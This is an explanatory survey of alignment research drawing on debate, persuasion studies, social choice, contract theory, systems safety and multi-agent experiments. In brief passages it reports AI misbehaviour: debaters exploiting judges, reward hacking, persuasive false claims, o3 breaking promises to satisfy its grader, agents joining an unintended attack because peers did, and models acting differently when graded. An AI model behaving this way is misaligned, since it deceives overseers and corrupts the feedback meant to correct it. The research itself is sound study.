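Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, neither of whom had any secret text. In a comparison condition, it played a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate or advice.

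| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Several people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate helped people, unlike a single adviser, but individual judges still finished only a little above the 50 percent they would have scored by guessing. When people answered a different question about the same topic after the debate, their accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent, which could easily have been chance. The best human result came from a weighted vote, an idea that Carro and colleagues took from research on the wisdom of crowds.

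Results with AI judges matter because people are too slow and expensive to judge everything a model does in training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AIs judged stronger ones' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique may therefore be enough, at least on problems with checkable answers.

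Judging debates is also only a step towards training an AI on them. Carro and colleagues describe one 2026 study in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another study they describe, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit their judge.

Human judges also have weaknesses that an AI could exploit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. On a 100-point scale, AI moved people's views on British policies 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

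The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that they had been lied to was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Most of the persuasive effect faded within months, but that would be too late in training, where a judge's verdict immediately becomes a reward.

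These were one-sided conversations, so they resemble the single adviser more than a debate, in which an opponent could expose false claims. They still suggest that debate needs limits on length and a way to check facts. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, so their results may not hold for AIs that can write at any length. The finding also justifies one of Irving and Askell's worries about their own plan, that human debaters might be poor liars and make judges look better than they are.

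### From social scientists to theorists

Irving later became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project pays researchers from many disciplines. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced grants in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. The institute chose the projects from more than 800 applications, and the fund had grown to £27 million. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI's behaviour, including what it should remember or forget. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, based on a talk Irving gave in October 2025, acknowledged a real chance that none of the projects would work out. It added that researchers still check data and outputs by hand even after automating human feedback, so human bias remains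 a problem for cognitive science to address.

UK AISI has since closed applications and said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Irving, the best-known advocate of bringing social scientists into alignment, has co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to combine theory, experiments on AI and heavy use of automated research. Its initial list of research areas includes debate, learning theory and game theory but no psychology, so the organisation is mainly for theorists and machine learning researchers, though the founders say the list may change.

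### What happens when people disagree?

Even people with excellent judgment can want different things. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups in its definition of value alignment. Economists and political scientists have long worked on a version of this problem in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

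Training from human feedback already involves such decisions. The usual method gives each answer a score and uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict how often people will prefer one to the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when the people giving feedback differ in ways the model's data doesn't capture, this method can act like a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another.

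Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 × 2 = 120 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 120 | 60% |
| B | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 140 | 70% |
| C | 60 × 0 = 0 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 | 20% |

B wins even though a majority ranks A first and so would choose it over either rival. The same thing happens in training if people compare every pair of answers equally often. With the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. B has the most wins, so it gets the highest score and the model learns to prefer it.

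If the developers leave out C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Including C makes B the winner, even though C is nobody's favourite. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns to value by choosing which answers to compare. B could still be a reasonable compromise, because nobody puts it last, whereas 40 people put A last. But the developers have adopted a voting rule, probably without knowing it.

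Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should deliberately choose who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. Social choice theory can't supply a perfect rule, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. But developers can use the theory to work out which conditions a rule breaks. For example, adding near-copies of an option shouldn't affect the outcome. This condition seems especially relevant to language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer.

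A model can also accommodate several views instead of favoring one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes models that present a range of reasonable views, adopt a perspective the user chooses, or give different answers in proportion to how common they are in a population. This works better for opinions than for actions, because a model must eventually carry out a request or refuse it.

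AI companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle drawn from this work to those it used for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its written rules for model behaviour and adopted some changes. Each company decided what to do with the answers it received, and neither exercise replaced the usual way of combining people's conflicting comparisons of model responses.

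### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have also studied the problem that nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compared this to the difficulty of writing a reward for an AI. A robot rewarded only for how fast it carries boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its way. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because people understand that a job includes more than its written terms. In a dispute, a court can fill a gap in the contract by asking what the parties would reasonably have expected.

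Economists argue that workers who earn a bonus only for what is easy to measure tend to neglect everything else, so an employer may do better with a weaker bonus. Developers might likewise get better behaviour from an AI by training it less hard on a reward that captures only part of what they want.

The comparison fails where contracts depend on the society around them. A robot doesn't fear losing its job or its reputation, and no court can make it pay for the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI would need a way to learn and respond to the norms that people use to fill gaps in contracts. Language models have since learned a great deal about those norms from text, but they don't always follow them. In the o3 experiments, the model usually broke an explicit promise when it believed that its grader wanted the task finished.

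### Who decides what counts as safe?

In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made the broader criticism that technical alignment leaves open which values an AI should follow, which harms matter and who gets to decide. A perfectly obedient AI could still harm people if its owner told it to, or give a few companies enormous power. Lazar and Nelson wanted AI safety to cover the whole system of people, institutions and technology, and to involve a wider range of experts and the communities affected. They also wanted people to ask whether some systems should be built at all.

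Technical researchers can reply that agreeing on values is of little use if nobody can make an AI follow them. Irving and Askell wrote mainly about aligning AI with one person because that was already hard enough, but they said that groups mattered too. In his 2025 talk, Irving also listed which humans an AI should obey among the details to be settled, and acknowledged that alignment is not the only problem.

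This is a good reason to keep working on technical methods, but not a good reason to postpone the other questions. Developers who train from human feedback already answer them when they choose whose feedback to use and how to combine it. A fairer way to choose who gives feedback would still not solve the obfuscated arguments problem, so the two sides are mostly describing different parts of alignment.

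### Accidents without a broken part

Safety engineers can study people, organisations and machines together using the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because many accidents happen even though every component works as designed. For example, software may follow its specification, but the specification may omit something about the machine the software controls. STAMP therefore treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, such as "the engine must not shut down before landing".

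Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, from regulators and managers down to operators and software, and what information each controller gets back. They ask what would happen if each instruction a controller can give were missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long. Finally, they look for what could cause these failures, such as a manager relying on outdated information, and add constraints to prevent them.

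Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) applied this method to AI in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*. They studied the databases that US states use to monitor prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, some of which include a risk score produced by machine learning. Their analysis covers what doctors and pharmacists do with the score, as well as how accurately it predicts misuse, which is what an ordinary test would check. A doctor might treat a high score as an instruction to refuse pain relief, and the people who maintain the score might never learn that a patient suffered as a result. They identified social and ethical risks and designed controls for them, but did not measure whether those controls reduced harm.

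Developers could analyse training from human feedback in the same way. The people who judge answers help control what the model learns, but much of their information comes from the model's writing. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that this information becomes unreliable when the model can make many claims quickly. Developers would need to give the judges a separate source of information, such as a fact-checker that the model can't influence, because telling them to be more careful would probably not fix the problem. Developers would also need to make someone responsible for stopping the training if the judges and the checker start to disagree.

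## Does alignment need a science of many interacting agents?

The person responsible for stopping a training run works for a company that has to deal with investors, competitors and a government. Jan Kulveit co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague in 2022 to study AI as part of such a system. The founders saw an alignment problem wherever two parties with different goals meet, such as a developer and its AI or a company and a state. ACS expects these problems to affect one another. For example, an AI that is good at understanding and persuading people could change politics even if it did exactly what its developer wanted. Researchers usually work on only one of these problems, however, and assume the rest can wait.

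### Agents made of agents

Game theory covers interactions between players at the same level, such as two companies. ACS wants an equally precise theory of the relation between a whole and its parts when both have goals, as a company and its employees do. In Filan's 2024 podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gave the example of a cult. The members want what the cult wants, so their goals don't conflict with the cult's, but they have lost much of their ability to act for themselves.

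In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with Claude, Kulveit set three requirements for the theory. It must describe wholes and parts with the same kind of mathematical object, that object must have goals, and the theory must cover cases in which a whole gains power at its parts' expense. Social choice theory doesn't meet the first requirement, because the individuals are agents but their collective decision isn't. Market models let the traders and the market influence each other, but mostly through bids and prices, so they leave out much of how people in a company affect one another.

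The theory would matter even for one person with one AI. Each person wants incompatible things, and an AI that serves them has to combine those wishes. ACS worries that an AI could make this easier by pressing its user to become more consistent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the approach as soon as ACS announced it. In his view, getting one AI to do what its developers intend is far harder and more lethal than any problem between companies or states, and requires unrelated skills. An employee who sold an AI company's code to a rival country might cause a catastrophe, but knowing how to prevent that doesn't help anyone build an AI that won't kill people. He suspected researchers chose the other problems because they looked easier to solve.

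Kulveit replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how change would happen. Yudkowsky imagined a sharp boundary between AIs too weak to help with alignment and AIs strong enough to kill everyone, while Kulveit expected both AI and politics to change continuously. In that case, the most powerful AI would still be weaker than the rest of the world combined, nobody could settle politics by taking control, and people would have to align a population of AI systems.

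A reader who shared Yudkowsky's reaction answered that the disagreement was not about continuity. Another noted that Kulveit had combined separate claims, including that AI would advance slowly and that some models would be safe enough to use yet capable enough to help with alignment. The first could be true without the second. These readers were right that slow progress could still end in disaster if nobody learned to align a single AI. But slow progress would also give companies and states more time to shape what AIs are trained to do, which is a reason to study those institutions too.

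In 2024 Kulveit called the theory "a bit of a moonshot" and acknowledged that the group was not there yet. ACS was also modelling agents with limited reasoning ability and running experiments in which language models negotiated. Some progress has since come from outside the group. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, where a high probability means that the agent favours an outcome as well as expecting it. Part i's satisfaction with outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). To combine two parts, they raise each part's probabilities to a weight, multiply them and rescale the results to add up to 1:

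P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂

Suppose two parts with equal weight both give outcome C a probability of 90 percent. The first gives A 9 percent and B 1 percent, and the second does the reverse. Their combination gives C about 94 percent and the others about 3 percent each. Each part's average satisfaction rises from −0.358 to −0.318, so both gain by joining. Lee and colleagues prove that the parts can't both gain when there are only two outcomes. Each outcome's combined probability then lies between the two parts' probabilities, so at least one part gets less of what it favours.

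The combination is the same kind of object as its parts, as Kulveit required. But the main results are about whether parts gain by joining, so they don't explain how a company might make its employees more loyal. The paper also proves, within its model, that strengthening a benevolent persona in an AI brings out an antagonistic one. Deliberately bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than strengthening the benevolent one alone. Developers could test this on a real language model.

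### Institutions that no longer need people

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had already argued that the field neglected problems involving many agents. In 2020 Critch expected industry to pay for research on making one AI serve one user, because customers want that. Nobody had a similar commercial reason to study what happens when many AIs serve many different people and organisations. In a scenario Critch published in 2021, companies automate their management and trade increasingly with one another. They eventually use up resources that people need to survive, without any company planning this or any single AI seizing power.

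Critch's frequent co-author David Krueger later developed a broader version with Kulveit, Douglas and others in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60 percent.

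AI could remove that dependence. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to a competitor that lets AIs make decisions, because AIs decide faster. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. They could try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies would use their growing wealth to turn law and public opinion against such protection. The economy might grow, and people might stay well off for a time while losing their say over what it produces. In the worst case, AIs would outbid people for land and energy.

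Kulveit compared this to countries that get most of their income from oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because their rulers depend less on the population. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources but still democratic. Kulveit answered that such countries probably had good institutions before the wealth arrived. The answer is mildly encouraging, because today's democracies would also have their institutions before AI replaced most workers.

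*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a sympathetic critic, disputes that everyone would lose power. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of companies and machines, who by default are people. A few people, including the leaders of a handful of governments and AI companies, would then hold most of the power. If their AIs were aligned, these leaders could ask them where events were heading and agree to stop. The critic guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A gradual problem would also leave more time to respond.

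Kulveit replied that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King no longer decides what the taxes are or how to spend them. An AI working for a government might likewise serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. Kulveit added that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence even the rich. One reader thought the royal example supported the opposite conclusion, because English kings lost their power through war and revolution rather than gradually.

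Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also finds too little conflict in the scenario. The scenario contains feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down, whereas people have often organised against technologies they feared. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect pressure from companies and states to weaken it. Neither paper measures how strong each force would be, which is a question for sociologists and historians.

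Both camps think that most people could lose their influence, so people outside a small elite would have good reason to worry whichever camp is right. The camps differ mainly over whether that elite would lose its influence too.

Direct evidence is scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs in real chatbot use that people have come away with distorted beliefs or value judgements that are not really their own. It distinguishes this from ordinary reliance on an AI's advice. The study raises the possibility that important work could drift away from human values if teams of people and AIs with this problem outcompeted everyone else, but it does not report having seen this happen.

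### Experiments on groups of AIs

In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on this subject, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. The report divides failures into miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, in which their goals differ; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete. It also lists seven conditions that can lead to such failures, including selection pressure, which favours some kinds of agent over others, and the effect of the networks that connect agents. Researchers tested examples of both in 2026.

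In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) had AI agents run simulated farms that grew either hops or barley. The agents had to trade to brew beer, then decided how much beer to send to humans and how much to use for expanding their farms. Each agent followed a short written constitution, which other agents could read before trading and the agent itself revised between rounds. Beer sent to humans could not be used for expansion, so selfish agents tended to take over, which resembles gradual disempowerment on a small scale.

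Chassang used evolutionary game theory to look for constitutions that would survive. Agents that simply shared their beer disappeared quickly. Agents that also refused to trade with selfish partners lasted longer. The strictest agents, which traded only with partners as strict as themselves, lasted longest but then collapsed abruptly. According to the mathematics of very large populations, they should have been stable.

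A second calculation, for small populations with frequent mutations, showed why. Once strict agents are in the minority, they have few trading partners but still give away their beer. The calculation suggested that agents should share and exclude others only while they form a large enough majority. In the simulation, humans got more beer, and for longer, under this rule than under the alternatives Chassang studied.

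The design came from a theory borrowed from biology and economics, and an experiment supported it. But agents that are losing stop providing for humans. The design also relies on agents being able to see one another's true principles, which would be hard to arrange with models that behave differently depending on who appears to be grading them.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents influence one another's opinions. The researchers gave each of 50 copies of a language model one of two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step they picked one copy at random, showed it the others' opinions and asked which it supported. The copies had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

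Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone holds the second. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the others while an outside field pulls them all in one direction. Atoms that already point against a weak field can stay that way. By analogy, a group of agents could stay stuck on an opinion that it would not have reached from an even split.

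Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 69 percent of the time. If 95 percent of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6 percent of the time, and the group settles with about 94 percent on the second. If h were 0.5, the group would return to the first opinion. For any β above 1, groups can get stuck when the size of h is below

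√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh reverses tanh. When β is 2, this limit is about 0.27.

By this calculation, a group could get stuck on its less favoured opinion for more than 60 percent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with a small version of Gemini and about 30 percent with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the limit on 20 random pairs for each model by starting groups with 95 percent of agents holding the less favoured opinion. The limit correctly separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that recovered.

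They also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents got the 50 ordinary ones to switch to a new opinion, which they kept after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For the most vulnerable pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10 percent of the group were enough. The theory's estimates of the number needed generally matched the results.

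Running a few groups in which most agents start with the same opinion would have been enough to show that groups get stuck. The physics added a way to calculate, from the choices of individual agents, which groups are vulnerable and how many stubborn agents would tip them. This is useful because nobody can test every combination of model, opinion and group size. But the set-up matched the magnet model unusually well, since the agents were identical, had no memory and could all see one another. It is more surprising that nine language models follow the same curve. A harder test would use agents that remember, reason and hear from only a few others.

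It is also unclear how much harm such a group would do. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, and their pairs of opinions include cats against dogs and pizza against pasta. Rewording the question moved some pairs across the limit. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) defines a society of agents as a large population with sustained interactions that develop over time, and agents without memory barely have such interactions.

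*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluator METR into a 2026 incident at OpenAI. METR found that agents took part in an attack they recognised as unintended, and that one justified continuing partly because its peers were doing it. Großmann also cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of several AIs can become better at reaching their goals while becoming less aligned. Testing each model alone could miss both kinds of failure.

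### Complexity scientists disagree about the danger

People who apply complexity science to AI risk reach very different conclusions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued with Thomas Woodside in 2022 that AI systems, the companies that build them and the surrounding society are all complex systems. Accidents in such systems rarely have a single cause, so Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to work on safety culture and institutions as well as technical methods. Their argument resembles the one behind STAMP. It is a good reason to spread effort widely, but it doesn't predict which failure will come first.

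The neuroscientist Karl Friston is more hopeful about populations of AIs. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), he and his colleagues proposed networks of people and AIs that share their beliefs in a common language. The design uses active inference, a theory in which a brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can change its beliefs or act to make the prediction come true. For example, someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea reaches for the cup.

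Kulveit considers this mathematics a promising start for a theory of agents made of agents, but calls it unfinished and wonders whether Friston's ambition to explain all living things goes too far. A practical difficulty is that, without fixed predictions, such a system would mostly act to make its surroundings predictable. Evolution therefore had to fix some predictions in advance, such as a normal body temperature. Developers would have to choose the fixed predictions for an AI, much as Byrnes thinks they will have to write its reward system.

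Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science, doubts that AI threatens humanity's existence and argued against the claim in a public debate in Toronto in 2023. Mitchell had earlier criticised the idea that a superintelligent machine could cause disaster by taking its instructions too literally, arguing that a machine that intelligent should understand what people mean. In a 2025 paper, Mitchell, the institute's president David Krakauer and the neuroscientist John Krakauer distinguished having many abilities from intelligence, which they associate with solving problems efficiently.

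This distinction matters for understanding minds, but an AI can still do something dangerous even if it needs enormous computing power to do it. An AI that understands people also may not do what they want, as o3 showed when it broke its promises.
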